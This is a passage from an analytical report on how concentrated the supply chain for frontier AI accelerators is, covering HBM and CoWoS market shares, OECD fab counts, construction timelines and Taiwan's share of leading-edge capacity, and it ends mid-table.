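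Cost and accumulated experience explain much of TSMC's lead, as Branwen argued. The queue for ASML's machines is now a further barrier. According to trend.at, some ASML customers already want to place orders for 2029 and 2030, so a newcomer with enough money for a fab would have to wait behind them. Luke Lin expects that even Intel, an established chipmaker, will not make chips in volume for outside customers on its planned 14A process until after 2030.

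Samsung is the obvious second source, but much of its capacity is already taken. Each HBM stack sits on a base die, a chip that connects the memory to the accelerator. Samsung makes the base dies for HBM4, the newest generation of this memory, on its own 4-nanometre logic process. Li reports that orders for them have filled Samsung's 4-nanometre lines, and Samsung may be able to charge 15% to 20% more for that work in the second half of 2026. A customer who turned to Samsung because of a shortage at TSMC would therefore be competing with Samsung's own memory business for capacity.

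### High-bandwidth memory

Akimitsu's HBM score uses shares of about 57% for SK Hynix, 22% for Samsung and 21% for Micron. Lapedus's *SK Hynix' Lead Shrinks In DRAM, HBM* gives the same three shares for the third quarter of 2025, from the research firm Counterpoint. The calculation is

57² + 22² + 21² = 3,249 + 484 + 441 = 4,174,

and 10,000 ÷ 4,174 is about 2.4. The market is as concentrated as one with 2.4 equal suppliers, although it has three.

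The shares have changed a lot since then. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) puts SK Hynix at 50%, Samsung at 33% and Micron at 18% in the second quarter of 2026 (the total exceeds 100% because of rounding). The index falls to about 3,900, equivalent to 2.6 firms of equal size. A year earlier, SK Hynix had 64% and the index was about 4,760.

Samsung may already have overtaken SK Hynix in HBM sales. The investment bank Bernstein estimates that Samsung sold $8.7 billion of HBM in the third quarter, against $7.6 billion for SK Hynix (권, 2026, *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*). The estimate comes from Korean export statistics, so it is less direct than company accounts. The bank UBS expects Samsung to ship 41% of all HBM in 2027, measured by storage capacity, and SK Hynix 39%. If Micron supplied the rest, the index would be about 3,600, close to the 3,333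 that three equal firms would give.

This shift makes the memory supply somewhat safer. In the second quarter of 2025, losing the largest maker would have removed 64% of HBM sales. On the UBS forecast, losing the largest maker in 2027 would remove 41% of shipments. The shift does not protect the supply from an event that stops all three makers, or both of the Korean firms, which together had about 83% of sales in the second quarter of 2026.

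New competitors face the same difficulties that have set back the leading firms. SK Hynix says its advantages in production yield, quality and customer trust ["cannot be replicated in a short period of time"](Jie).

The company made that claim on its second-quarter earnings call, according to *Samsung narrows HBM gap with SK hynix* (Jie, 2026). It has an obvious interest in saying so, but its own troubles with HBM4 support the claim. 권 reports that problems with the memory's data signals delayed customers' approval and pushed mass production back to the third quarter of 2026. If the market leader can lose months this way, a firm that has never made HBM should expect longer delays.

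Samsung took a different risk by building HBM4 from a newer generation of memory chip than its rivals used, as the Korean journalist 박 explains in *삼성전자, 2Q HBM 점유율 21%→33% '껑충'* (2026). Newer processes yield fewer working chips at first, so Samsung had to raise its yield quickly to sell in volume.

Skill in making ordinary memory is not enough to make HBM. The Chinese company CXMT raised its share of DRAM, the general type of memory chip that makers stack to build HBM, from 4% to 10% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, but Counterpoint does not list it among HBM suppliers.

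### Advanced packaging

TSMC does about 90% of CoWoS packaging, by TrendForce's 2025 figure, which Akimitsu squares to get 8,100. CoWoS is TSMC's own method, so its high share is partly a matter of definition. Intel sells a competing method, EMIB, which connects chips through small silicon bridges in the substrate and needs no full-sized interposer. If accelerator designers can switch to EMIB, the relevant market is larger than CoWoS and TSMC's share of it is smaller. The market for all advanced packaging is too broad a measure, because it includes much work unrelated to accelerators. The research firm Yole expects revenue in that market to grow from $46 billion in 2024 to $79.4 billion in 2030. TSMC's share of the relevant market is probably a little below 90%, because few designers have moved to EMIB yet.

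Outside packaging companies are the more immediate source of extra capacity. Wang (2026) reports in *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion* that TSMC's partners were adding capacity in July. One of the largest, ASE of Taiwan, raised its planned 2026 investment from $7 billion to $8.5 billion, according to Li, and expects to receive bonding machines designed for the CoWoS process.

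A designer takes a large risk in trying a new packager. Epoch AI estimates that HBM grew from about half of the component cost of AI chips at the start of 2024 to about two-thirds at the end of 2025. When a packager spoils a unit, most of the loss is therefore the cost of the memory, which the designer may not be able to replace. This gives customers a strong reason to stay with a company that has already packaged millions of their chips.

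### How much loss each stage could absorb

Spare capacity can mean idle machines or machines making products that matter less to the highest bidder. All four stages had very little idle capacity in late 2026, but they differ in how much capacity AI companies could take from other customers.

According to Epoch AI's data, the four big American designers used only about 11% of leading-edge logic wafers in 2024 and 2025, but nearly all the HBM by late 2025. Their share of CoWoS fell from nearly all to between 80% and 85% after TSMC expanded.

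These percentages put an upper limit on how much capacity each stage could lose before AI chip output falls. Suppose AI designers use a share *a* of a stage's capacity and some event removes a share *x*. If the designers can outbid every other customer, their output doesn't fall until *x* exceeds 1 − *a*. Above that, it falls to (1 − *x*)/*a* of its old level. The table applies this to the 2025 shares, using 82.5% for CoWoS and treating "nearly all" HBM as 100%.

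| Share of the stage's capacity lost | Fall in AI chips if logic is hit | Fall if CoWoS is hit | Fall if HBM is hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| 30% | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| 50% | 0% | 39% | 50% |
| 90% | 9% | 88% | 90% |

AI companies could probably afford to outbid other buyers of logic. Akimitsu uses a standard result from cost theory, that a 1% rise in an input's price raises the product's cost by 1% times the input's share of that cost. HBM made up about two-thirds of component cost at the end of 2025, which leaves at most a third for logic. Even if the price of logic wafers doubled, a designer's component costs would rise by no more than a third.

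The logic column greatly understates the effect of losing TSMC. It implies that the industry could lose 90% of leading-edge capacity, roughly TSMC's whole share on the higher reading of Luke Lin's forecast, and make only 9% fewer AI chips. The calculation treats all leading-edge wafers as interchangeable, but engineers design an accelerator for one manufacturer's process and would have to rework the design before Samsung or Intel could make it. The table therefore applies only to a partial loss within TSMC, where a phone chip and an accelerator may use the same process.

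The CoWoS figures may also overstate spare capacity. Epoch AI counts only four designers, and some of the remaining 15% to 20% of capacity probably goes to other companies' AI chips. If Nvidia took over that capacity, a different AI developer would lose chips instead.

### The shortages of late 2026

Logic capacity was comfortable because AI used only a small share of it, and that share has been rising. AI server chips kept TSMC's 5-, 4- and 3-nanometre lines full in the second quarter of 2026, as orders for new iPhones were arriving, according to the Taiwanese journalist 蘇 in *台積越吃越多！全球晶圓代工產值創新高 市占72.5%稱王* (2026). Chen reports in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight as AWS, MediaTek, TPU shift capacity* (2026) that TSMC's 3-nanometre, 2-nanometre and CoWoS capacity were in short supply by September. Nvidia and Apple took most of it, and Amazon's chip division had recently gained a larger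 allocation at 3 nanometres.

A designer who needs more wafers now has to take them from Apple, one of the few customers that could match Nvidia's offer, or from another AI company. If AI chips came to use 40% of a process, that process could lose 60% of its capacity before AI output had to fall, instead of the 89% that the 2025 figures imply. Losing half would in theory still leave enough capacity for AI chips, but almost none for phones and PCs.

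Epoch AI forecasts a memory shortage through 2027, but TrendForce's *HBM Industry Analysis* (2026) predicted in February that supply and demand would converge because new accelerators were late and customers had built up stocks. SK Hynix had spare HBM capacity for a time in 2026, and moved some production to ordinary DRAM for servers and low-power devices while it waited for customers to approve its HBM4.

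That move suggests that memory makers also have reserve capacity. *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장* (박, 2026) cites TrendForce's figure of $72.8 billion for Samsung's total DRAM revenue in the third quarter. Bernstein's estimate of Samsung's HBM sales is about 12% of that. For SK Hynix, the share is about 14%. Most of what these companies sell is ordinary memory, and they could in principle convert some of those production lines to HBM.

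The reserve is smaller than the percentages suggest. Making HBM takes more than DRAM wafers, because the chips must also be stacked and connected. Ordinary memory has also become extremely profitable, and the main buyers driving up its price are the American cloud companies, which buy or design the accelerators too. Moving capacity to HBM would give them more accelerators but less memory for the servers around them.

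Contracts slow any such shift. SK Hynix has long-term agreements with 14 major customers (Hsiao, 2026, *SK Hynix's record quarter shows AI demand turning memory into a contracted, supply-limited business*). Long-term agreements also cap the price on about half of all DRAM purchases, 박 reports. If a memory maker stopped, customers with contracts at the remaining firms would probably keep their supply, and other buyers would have to compete for the rest. A frontier developer's exposure would then depend heavily on the memory contracts its chip supplier had already signed.

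### What market shares leave out

Most of these shares measure revenue, which may not match physical output when prices differ. In September 2026 Samsung's HBM exports were worth about four times as much per kilogram as SK Hynix's. Bernstein took this as a sign that Samsung was selling more of the newest product. The gap does not mean that Samsung charged four times the price, but it does make the two firms' revenue shares a poor guide to how many accelerators would lack memory if one of them stopped production.

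Separate indexes for each stage also hide firms that appear in more than one. TSMC leads in both logic and packaging. Samsung makes HBM, the base dies underneath it, and leading-edge logic for other companies. Trouble at Samsung could therefore reduce the supply of memory and remove the main alternative to TSMC at the same time.

A supplier's size is a poor guide to whether customers could replace it. The most extreme mineral in Akimitsu's data is gallium, which is used in some chips. China produces 99% of the primary supply, which gives an index of 9,804, almost the same as ASML's. Gallium is a negligible part of a chip's cost, so a steep price rise would hardly matter, but a complete cut-off could stop production of the chips that need it. Gallium is a by-product of refining aluminium ore, and Western refineries already process about a third of the world's alumina without recovering much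 gallium. Akimitsu cites an assessment that existing ore and zinc streams could yield five times current production if refiners installed the equipment. EUV machines have no comparable reserve, so the two markets would take very different lengths of time to recover.

A supplier with a small market share can still be essential to a particular chip. Micron had 18% of HBM sales in the second quarter of 2026, but if a designer had approved only Micron's memory for a chip, losing Micron would stop that chip's production until another supplier qualified.

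Counting by country instead of by organisation can also turn a low index into a high one. Akimitsu finds that the organisations producing frontier AI models score about 500 when counted separately but more than 5,500 when grouped by nationality, because nearly all are American or Chinese. Grouping the HBM makers Samsung and SK Hynix together as Korean also raises the index for the second quarter of 2026, from about 3,900 to about 7,200.

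Market share also doesn't show how a firm's production is spread across plants. A company with half the market counts the same whether it has one plant or ten, but a fire that closed its only plant would remove 50% of the market's supply, while a fire that closed one of ten equal plants would remove 5%.

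## Plant counts: how many factories stand behind the firms

The fullest public count of chip plants, or fabs, comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Its 2025 paper *The chip landscape* covers 1,433 fabs, of which 1,326 were making chips in September 2025. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) counted 1,470, and the industry association SEMI lists more than 1,500. Nearly all of these plants have nothing to do with AI.

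### What the OECD counted

The OECD's main source is a quarterly list of fabs that SEMI sells. The OECD added two databases from the research firm TechInsights, dating from 2023 and 2024, and checked all three sources against company accounts, interviews and press reports.

The OECD measures a fab's capacity in wafer starts per month, the largest number of wafers the fab can begin processing. Because fabs use wafers of different sizes, it converts all capacity to 8-inch wafers. A 12-inch wafer has 2.25 times the area of an 8-inch one, so a leading-edge fab that can start 40,000 12-inch wafers a month appears in the data as 90,000. These figures don't account for chip size or the share of chips that work, so they can't be converted directly into a number of accelerators.

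The capacity figures are the data sellers' informed guesses, and the OECD gives no margins of error for them. Chinese totals are probably too low because Chinese companies disclose little. The databases also disagree about which processes a company runs. The OECD found that Samsung's website listed eleven logic processes, while SEMI listed five and TechInsights eight. Neither database included the 4-nanometre process that Samsung uses for the base dies of its newest HBM.

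In the OECD's data, 48 fabs can make "advanced logic", meaning logic chips below 20 nanometres. Their average capacity is 72,000 wafer starts a month, which implies a world total of about 3.46 million. The OECD gives separate figures for the three largest producers, and the last row of the table is the remainder.

| Location of fabs | Capacity in 8-inch wafers a month | The same in 12-inch wafers | Share |
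|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 1.55 million | 690,000 | 45% |
| United States | 0.84 million | 370,000 | 24% |
| China | 0.39 million | 170,000 | 11% |
| Everywhere else | about 0.68 million | 300,000 | 20% |

Taiwan's 45% is about half the share people usually quote for the island, because the 20-nanometre limit includes several older generations. Much of the American capacity also belongs to Intel, which has mostly made its own processors.

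### From 48 fabs to the ones that make accelerators

The figure of 48 is an approximate upper bound on the number of fabs behind frontier accelerators. The true number could be higher, because the OECD could not assign a chip type to 375 fabs and TSMC has started up new fabs since the count. Few are likely to be missing, though, because a large, modern logic fab is hard to overlook.

Most of the 48 drop out if only fabs with EUV machines are counted. The OECD treats these machines as necessary at 5 nanometres and below. This excludes the 16-, 14- and 10-nanometre generations and all of China's fabs. Semiconductor Engineering's *EUV's Future Looks Even Brighter* reported that five companies could make chips with EUV in 2025. Three of them make leading-edge logic, and the other two are presumably memory makers.

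The OECD does not say how many fabs have EUV, and its agreements with the data sellers restrict what it can publish about single firms. Capacity figures allow a rough estimate. *TSMC, AI 수요에 첨단 반도체 증산⋯美·日 생산도 확대* (정, 2026) relays Taiwanese press reports that TSMC will be able to process 180,000 wafers a month at 3 nanometres and 90,000 at 2 nanometres by the end of 2026. The reports give no figure for the 5-nanometre generation, which includes TSMC's 4-nanometre process. *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) puts 5-nanometre chips at 33% of wafer revenue and 3-nanometre chips at 30%. Newer wafers cost more, so TSMC probably makes at least as many wafers at 5 nanometres as at 3. Assuming 180,000 a month at 5 nanometres as well, the total for the three generations is 450,000.

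The number of fabs depends on how big a fab is. The OECD's average of 72,000 small wafers equals 32,000 large ones. TSMC's newest units may be smaller. SemiWiki reports that TSMC is starting up five phases of 2-nanometre fabs in a single year. A phase is a section of a large fab, built and equipped separately. If those five phases supply the 110,000 wafers a month that 정 reports for mid-2027, each averages 22,000. Dividing 450,000 by the two sizes gives 14 to 20 fabs for TSMC. If TSMC has between 78% and 90% of all such capacity, as in Luke Lin's forecast for 2028, Samsung and Intel bring the total to between 16 and 26.

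| Group of fabs | Number | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| All fabs in production | 1,326 | OECD count |
| Able to make logic below 20 nanometres | 48 | OECD count |
| Logic at 5 nanometres and below, which needs EUV | about 16 to 26 | Estimate from capacity |
| TSMC's 5-, 4- and 3-nanometre fabs, which make most accelerators | about 11 to 16 | Estimate from capacity |
| TSMC's 3-nanometre fabs, which make Nvidia's Rubin | about 6 to 8 | Estimate from capacity |
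| Approved for one particular accelerator | No public count | |

These estimates could easily be wrong by a third. The groups overlap because one fab can run two generations, and TSMC is converting some 5-nanometre machines to 3-nanometre work. The last row matters most to chip designers, because they test and approve each chip on the line that will make it. The count for Rubin is between one fab and about eight.

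TSMC's *Fab Capacity* lists nine fabs that use 12-inch wafers: six in Taiwan and one each in the United States, China and Japan. The six in Taiwan, which TSMC calls GIGAFABs, can each process more than 100,000 wafers a month. TSMC puts their combined capacity above 13 million wafers a year, or about 180,000 a month each. The six together therefore have the capacity of roughly 34 fabs of the OECD's average size.

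Few of TSMC's nine fabs can make frontier accelerators. The Japanese one makes specialty chips. TSMC (2026) says the American one has been in volume production since late 2024, but *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reports that it runs a 4-nanometre process. Rubin logic dies need a 3-nanometre process, and TSMC was still building or equipping its first 3-nanometre fabs outside Taiwan in the second half of 2026, so for now all of these dies come from Taiwan.

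### Memory and packaging

The OECD counts 79 memory fabs, which make DRAM or NAND (NAND stores data in phones and solid-state drives). South Korea has the most capacity, with 4.58 million wafer starts a month in 8-inch equivalents, followed by China with 2.37 million and Japan with 2.21 million. HBM uses only DRAM, and only from three firms, so the number of fabs behind it must be well below 79. The OECD does not break down the 79 any further.

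HBM brings in about 13% of the Korean makers' DRAM revenue. If it used the same share of all Korean memory capacity, that would be about 265,000 12-inch wafers a month. The OECD reports that several new memory fabs from the three HBM makers will each handle 150,000 to 200,000, so two such fabs could in principle make all the Korean HBM chips. The makers could also spread the work across a dozen older fabs. Revenue is a poor guide to wafer use, and the OECD data don't show which arrangement is closer to the truth. The data also leave out the plants where memory makers stack the finished chips.

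The OECD's data cover only work done on wafers, so they leave out packaging, though it plans to add assembly, packaging and testing later. TSMC's list of fabs also leaves out its packaging plants, and the only reliable public total for CoWoS is in wafers a month. Brown (2026), in *TSMC Symposium*, reports that five of the plants TSMC has under construction are for advanced packaging, but doesn't say how many advanced packaging plants are already running.

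Packaging is easier to count by country. In January 2026, TSMC was still applying for permits for its first advanced packaging plant in Arizona, so its own CoWoS work takes place in Taiwan. Dies from the American fab must be shipped there, or to another company's packaging plant, before they become accelerators.

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) write that only "a handful" of fabs, packaging plants, HBM producers and EUV suppliers exist worldwide, and conclude that governments could halt the production of new chips if an international AI agreement failed. Both work at the Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. Their evidence is the small number of firms at each stage. "A handful" is accurate for those firms and for TSMC's sites, but too low for individual fabs. Koopmanschap and Barten also set aside the legal, commercial and sovereignty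 problems that would determine whether a government could close a plant in another country.

### Why one fab can seldom do another's work

A large number of plants protects supply only if one can replace another, and the OECD concludes that they mostly can't. A fab built for power or analog chips cannot make logic or memory. The two kinds of fab that AI depends on are the most specialised: 96% of advanced logic fabs make only advanced logic, and more than 88% of memory fabs make only memory. The 48 logic fabs and 79 memory fabs are therefore separate pools, and a memory fab with idle machines would not help a designer short of logic dies.

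Fabs with the same generation label are also often incompatible. In the OECD's example, a company that wants a second source for a 40-nanometre power-management chip would find another manufacturer's 40-nanometre process of little use if it were tuned for radio chips. Advanced packaging makes switching manufacturers even harder, because a chip designed around TSMC's process and packaging would need replacements for both.

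TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told investors in July 2026 that switching manufacturers takes about five years. The customer has to learn the new process, make test chips, work through the problems with the manufacturer, wait for capacity and then increase production. In January he had estimated two to three years to learn a process well enough to design for it and one to two more to raise output after the customer approves the product, or three to five in total.

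Wei was answering questions about competitors, so he had an incentive to make leaving TSMC sound hard. His five years also include the time a manufacturer needs to prepare capacity, and a designer could skip some of that by moving to a process Samsung already runs in volume. But Nvidia plans to replace Rubin with Rubin Ultra within about a year, so even a three-year move would deliver a chip two or three generations old. In practice the designer would move a future chip instead and lose sales of the current one in the meantime.

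Designers can shorten the gap by preparing two versions of a chip from the start. Tesla is doing this with AI5, a chip for its own products that both TSMC and Samsung will make. Tom's Hardware's *Musk confirms Tesla AI5 and AI6* quotes Elon Musk as saying the versions differ slightly because the two companies "translate designs to physical form differently". Tesla wants its software to run identically on both. Preparing two versions means paying for a second physical design, a second set of test chips and a second approval, then buying wafers from two suppliers. Few companies would pay for that unless they thought losing a supplier was a real possibility, or wanted a better price from both.

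Moving a chip between two of TSMC's own fabs is much easier, because the process is the same. TSMC manages its six GIGAFABs through one central system and advertises cheaper requalification, the testing that a customer repeats when its chip moves to a new line. It does not publish how long requalification takes. TSMC can also shift some work between its 7-, 5- and 3-nanometre lines. Both options help after a partial loss if the receiving fab has room, but in late 2026 that fab would have had to displace another customer's wafers.

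### One campus, several fabs

Chip companies build fabs next to one another to save money. Wei told investors in January that a cluster of fabs in Arizona would raise productivity and lower costs. As companies add buildings to existing campuses, the number of fabs grows faster than the number of locations.

Whether that matters depends on what goes wrong. A fire usually starts in one building, and people can often stop it from spreading, but an earthquake shakes every building on the campus at once. On a hypothetical campus with six equal fabs, suppose that each year every fab has a 1% chance of a fire that stops it, and the campus has a 1% chance of an earthquake that stops all six.

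| | Chance in a year | Output lost | Average yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire in at least one fab | 5.9% | usually one sixth | 1% |
| Earthquake | 1% | all of it | 1% |

The average loss is the same, but the two risks call for different precautions. Fires happen more often, but the other five fabs keep working and can take over some orders, whereas the rare earthquake stops all six. Spreading the fabs across distant regions would leave the average loss unchanged but nearly eliminate the chance of losing all six at once.

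The invented numbers are too simple because earthquakes rarely damage every building equally, and a strong one can reach more than one campus. TSMC's six GIGAFABs therefore count as about 34 places for a fire, six or fewer for an earthquake, and one for a blockade or a government order.

### The counts side by side

Based on these counts, the table gives the smallest number of firms, plants or countries whose loss would cause each of the three kinds of halt. "Plants" means fabs of roughly the OECD's average size. The first row covers frontier accelerators from the big American designers. In that halt, production of Chinese accelerators and the few AI chips that Samsung makes would continue.

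| Kind of halt | Firms | Plants | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no frontier accelerators leave the factories | 1 (high confidence) | 11 to 16 logic fabs; packaging may need fewer, but has no public count (low) | 1 (medium) |
| Output stops growing | 1 (high) | At least 2 or 3 for each year of growth (low) | 1 (high) |
| The next generation is not built | 1 (high) | Between 1 and 8 (low) | 1 (high until 3-nanometre fabs open abroad) |

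The firm is TSMC in all three rows, though losing ASML would also stop growth after some months. The country is Taiwan, with the Netherlands as the alternative in the second row. Confidence in the first row's country is only medium because the American fab could still make 4-nanometre dies, and a packager outside Taiwan might be able to finish some of them.

The growth figure comes from TSMC's 3-nanometre capacity, which 정 puts at 120,000 to 130,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 and 180,000 a year later. The increase equals the capacity of about two or three fabs. Losing that many would cancel one year's growth at 3 nanometres, and growth would resume with the next year's new fabs. Even then, output of AI chips might keep growing by taking capacity from phone chips.

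## Construction records: whether the number of plants is growing

Losing a few fabs would matter less if companies were quickly adding others elsewhere. Semiconductor Engineering's *Annual Global IC Fabs And Facilities Report* lists more than 170 notable investments in chip plants and related facilities in 2025, but few of them concern frontier accelerators, and much of the new capacity for those is still going to Taiwan. According to a transcript published by 张 (2026), in *台积电法说会*, C.C. Wei told investors in October that TSMC had nearly 20 factories under construction. The company plans to build 13 advanced fabs and packaging plants in Taiwan over the next few years and five or six abroad, so about 70% of the new plants would be in Taiwan.

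### New logic fabs outside Taiwan

TSMC's largest foreign project is in Arizona. The company announced a $12 billion investment there in 2020 and now plans to spend $265 billion. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) lists 12 plants under that plan, including packaging plants. Only one of them makes chips so far.

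TSMC's first Arizona fab makes 4-nanometre chips, and the share of its chips that work is comparable to that in Taiwan, according to City of Phoenix's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona*. TSMC has finished the building for a second fab and is installing machines. Wei expects it to start volume production of 3-nanometre chips in the third quarter of 2027. Machines for the third fab, which will make 2-nanometre chips, should start arriving in September 2027, Chen reports.

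TSMC broke ground on its fifth Arizona fab on 4 December 2026 but gave no production date, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). At the ceremony, President Trump put the investment at $365 billion, but TSMC then said it was still $265 billion.

TSMC also plans a 3-nanometre fab in Japan for 2028 and is looking at sites in Texas. Wei said the company was discussing using Terafab, a fab Elon Musk plans to build, on the condition that TSMC would operate it.

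Samsung's new fab in Taylor, Texas, will use a 2-nanometre process. Trial runs could begin in mid-to-late December 2026, with mass production in 2027 (Free Press Journal, *Samsung's Texas Chip Plant To Begin Trial Operations In December*, 2026). The main customer is Tesla, which has a $16.5 billion contract for its AI6 chip. The fab will also make Tesla's AI5, a chip for self-driving systems (Nam, *Samsung Taylor fab enters production phase for Tesla's AI5 chip*, 2026).

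Samsung's Taylor fab will therefore supply few chips to AI data centres at first. Broadcom, an American chip designer, might order 2-nanometre chips from Samsung, but Liang (2026), in *Samsung's US 2nm ramp faces no room for error*, argues that Samsung must first show competitive yields and steady output. The fab is also unlikely to sit idle as spare capacity, because Samsung expects demand for its 8-nanometre and newer processes to exceed capacity in 2027, according to 권 (2026), in *삼성전자 "내년 8나노 이하 가동률 100% 넘을 것"…美 테일러 팹 가동*.

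*Fab Tracker February 2026* (2026), a list of chip-plant projects, reports that early in 2026 Intel was increasing production on 18A, its newest process, in Arizona but had no major outside customer and had not set a date for its planned fab in Ohio. In Japan, the government-supported start-up Rapidus made a 2-nanometre prototype in 2025 and aimed to begin production in 2027. *Fab Tracker October 2025* (2025) put Rapidus's planned spending for 2026 at about $8 billion. TSMC's budget for the same year is $60 billion to $64 billion.

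| Project | Process | Status in late 2026, or latest report | Volume production |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC Arizona, fab 1 | 4 nm | Operating | Since late 2024 |
| TSMC Arizona, fab 2 | 3 nm | Installing machines | Third quarter of 2027 |
| TSMC Arizona, fab 3 | 2 nm and newer | Under construction | By the end of the decade |
| TSMC Arizona, fab 4 | Not stated | Site preparation in July | No firm date |
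| TSMC Arizona, fab 5 | Not stated | Ground broken in December | No date |
| TSMC Japan, fab 2 | 3 nm | In progress | 2028 |
| Samsung Taylor, fab 1 | 2 nm | Preparing trial runs | 2027 |
| Samsung Taylor, fab 2 | Not stated | Construction expected to start in November | 2030 |
| Intel Arizona | 18A | Increasing output in February | Under way |
| Intel Ohio | Not stated | No date in February | No date |
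| Rapidus, Japan | 2 nm | Prototype made in 2025 | 2027 goal |

Plant capacities are harder to find than dates. TSMC says only that the whole Arizona site will produce "tens of thousands" of wafers a month. According to the City of Phoenix, about 30% of TSMC's capacity at 2 nanometres and below will be in Arizona once the company finishes every fab it has announced.

### New memory and packaging plants

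Memory makers are expanding even faster. The OECD counts planned and unfinished fabs for ordinary memory (DRAM and NAND) that would add 2.36 million wafer starts a month in South Korea, 1.71 million in the United States and 0.38 million in China. These figures are in 8-inch wafers. The Korean increase equals about 1.05 million 12-inch wafers a month and would raise the country's capacity by half.

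The OECD doesn't separate HBM from other memory, so the pipeline can't be used to count new HBM lines. Micron has the largest share of the planned American capacity in the pipeline, counting chips of all kinds. Semiconductor Engineering reports that Micron is also building an advanced memory fab in Japan, and that SK Hynix may spend 600 trillion won, about $407 billion, on a cluster of fabs at Yongin in South Korea. The new memory plants will therefore spread HBM production over more sites and probably more countries, but outside China they belong mostly to the three companies that already make HBM.

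Packaging plants are further behind. TSMC began early construction work on its first Arizona packaging plant in 2026. Electronics360's *TSMC to build 5 more Arizona fabs* (2026) reported in January that two packaging plants there would open by 2028. ASE is investing $578.6 million in a new advanced packaging plant in Kaohsiung, Taiwan.

Chen (2026), in *TSMC's AI bottleneck spills demand across the semiconductor supply chain*, reports that tight capacity at TSMC is sending demand to other chip manufacturers and to packaging and testing firms. Nvidia's expansion with Amkor and SPIL is part of this shift, and Intel's EMIB gives designers another packaging option. These orders add suppliers only if designers approve their chips for the new packaging lines.

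### How past announcements turned out

Companies usually announce a fab years before it can make anything, so how far to trust these plans depends on how earlier ones turned out. Four projects have both an early date and a current one to compare.

| Project | Earlier plan | Result or current plan | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC Arizona, fab 1 | 4 nm in 2024 (announced in 2022) | Volume production in late 2024 | None |
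| TSMC Arizona, fab 2 | 3 nm in 2026 (announced in 2022) | Third quarter of 2027 | About 1 year late |
| Samsung Taylor, fab 1 | Second half of 2024 (announced in 2021) | 2027 | 2 to 3 years late |
| TSMC Japan, fab 2 | 6 nm in 2027 (listed in February 2026) | 3 nm in 2028 | 1 year later, newer process |

The Arizona dates come from TSMC (2022), and the Taylor date comes from Samsung's *Investment in Fabrication Plant* (2021). Whether a fab counts as early or late depends on which planned date is used. According to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Fab 2 in Arizona to begin mass production* (2026), TSMC postponed its 3-nanometre Arizona fab to 2028, then brought it forward in January 2026 because American customers wanted chips sooner. The fab is therefore early relative to the 2028 plan.

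Four projects are too few for a reliable average, and the table omits companies that dropped their plans. Still, none of these fabs was more than three years late, and strong demand shortened one delay. The other risk is that a project has no date, as with Intel's Ohio fab.

Lists of projects also go out of date quickly. *Fab Tracker February 2026* still listed 2026 for Arizona's 3-nanometre fab and 2027 for its 2-nanometre fab, although TSMC had announced a later date for the 3-nanometre fab the month before. A date for the first machines is better evidence than a production target, because a company has to install and adjust its machines before making chips in volume.

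TSMC had started building the 3-nanometre Arizona fab by December 2022 and expects production in the third quarter of 2027, nearly five years later. At the same pace, its newest fab, begun in December 2026, would start production in the second half of 2031. Varadarajan, Koch-Weser and colleagues (2024), in *Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain*, likewise found that a new fab can take five years or more.

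### Taiwan's lead if everyone finished their plants

The OECD's September 2025 pipeline data give a rough idea of how the geography would change. They cover all logic below 20 nanometres, in millions of 8-inch wafer starts a month.

| | In production | Planned or under construction | Total if finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 1.55 | 0.47 | 2.02 |
| United States | 0.84 | 0.62 | 1.46 |
| Taiwan's lead | 0.71 | | 0.56 |
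| Taiwan's capacity divided by the American | 1.85 | | 1.38 |

Taiwan would still have 38% more capacity than the United States, down from 85% more today. The other leading builders would together add 0.52 million. World capacity would grow by almost half, from about 3.46 million to 5.07 million, and Taiwan's share would fall from 45% to 40%. At today's average fab size, the added capacity equals about 22 fabs on top of the present 48.

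The result is sensitive to delays. If Taiwan finished all its projects while the United States completed only half of its planned capacity, the ratio would be 1.76, close to today's. The data also predate the four extra Arizona plants that TSMC announced in July 2026 and some of its latest plans for Taiwan, such as another 3-nanometre fab in Tainan for 2028.

For AI chips, Taiwan's lead is larger than these totals suggest, because Intel's fabs account for much of the American capacity. If TSMC puts 30% of its 2-nanometre and newer capacity in Arizona and nearly all the rest in Taiwan, Taiwan will have more than twice as much as Arizona. That would still be a big change from late 2026, when all Rubin logic dies come from Taiwan.

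### Why a new plant may not be an independent one

A plant in another country protects supply only if it can keep working when the older plants stop. TSMC's 4-nanometre Arizona fab still depends on packaging plants elsewhere. If its 3-nanometre fab there opens in 2027 and the Arizona packaging plants open in 2028, that fab would also spend some months sending its dies abroad to be packaged into accelerators. Those dies would be the right generation for a Rubin-class chip. TSMC hasn't announced which chips the Arizona packaging lines will handle.

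Even with packaging nearby, the plants would need substrates and HBM, much of it from South Korea. Varadarajan and colleagues write that production of chip-making materials remains concentrated in East Asia. They expect material suppliers to follow the new fabs to the United States and Europe, but think equipment manufacturing will be much harder to diversify because it is so specialised.

All the leading-edge fabs also need ASML's machines, parts and technicians. A failure at ASML would affect a new fab in Texas as well as those in Arizona and Taiwan, even though the Texas fab has a different owner from the Arizona one and a different national grid from the Taiwan one. Companies building fabs also compete for the same limited supply of machines. TSMC told investors in October that equipment was scarce and that it was working with suppliers well in advance. If TSMC gets a machine sooner for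 Taiwan, another fab may get one later.

TSMC's Arizona plants rely on engineers and production experience from Taiwan, where staff learn to run new processes first. The company began volume production at 2 nanometres in Taiwan at the end of 2025 and plans to do the same in Arizona by the end of the decade. If the Taiwanese fabs were lost, Arizona could keep running its existing processes, but the next generation could be delayed for years.

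The table shows how much protection the Arizona site would give in four cases.

| Event | Late 2026 | After TSMC opens packaging in Arizona |
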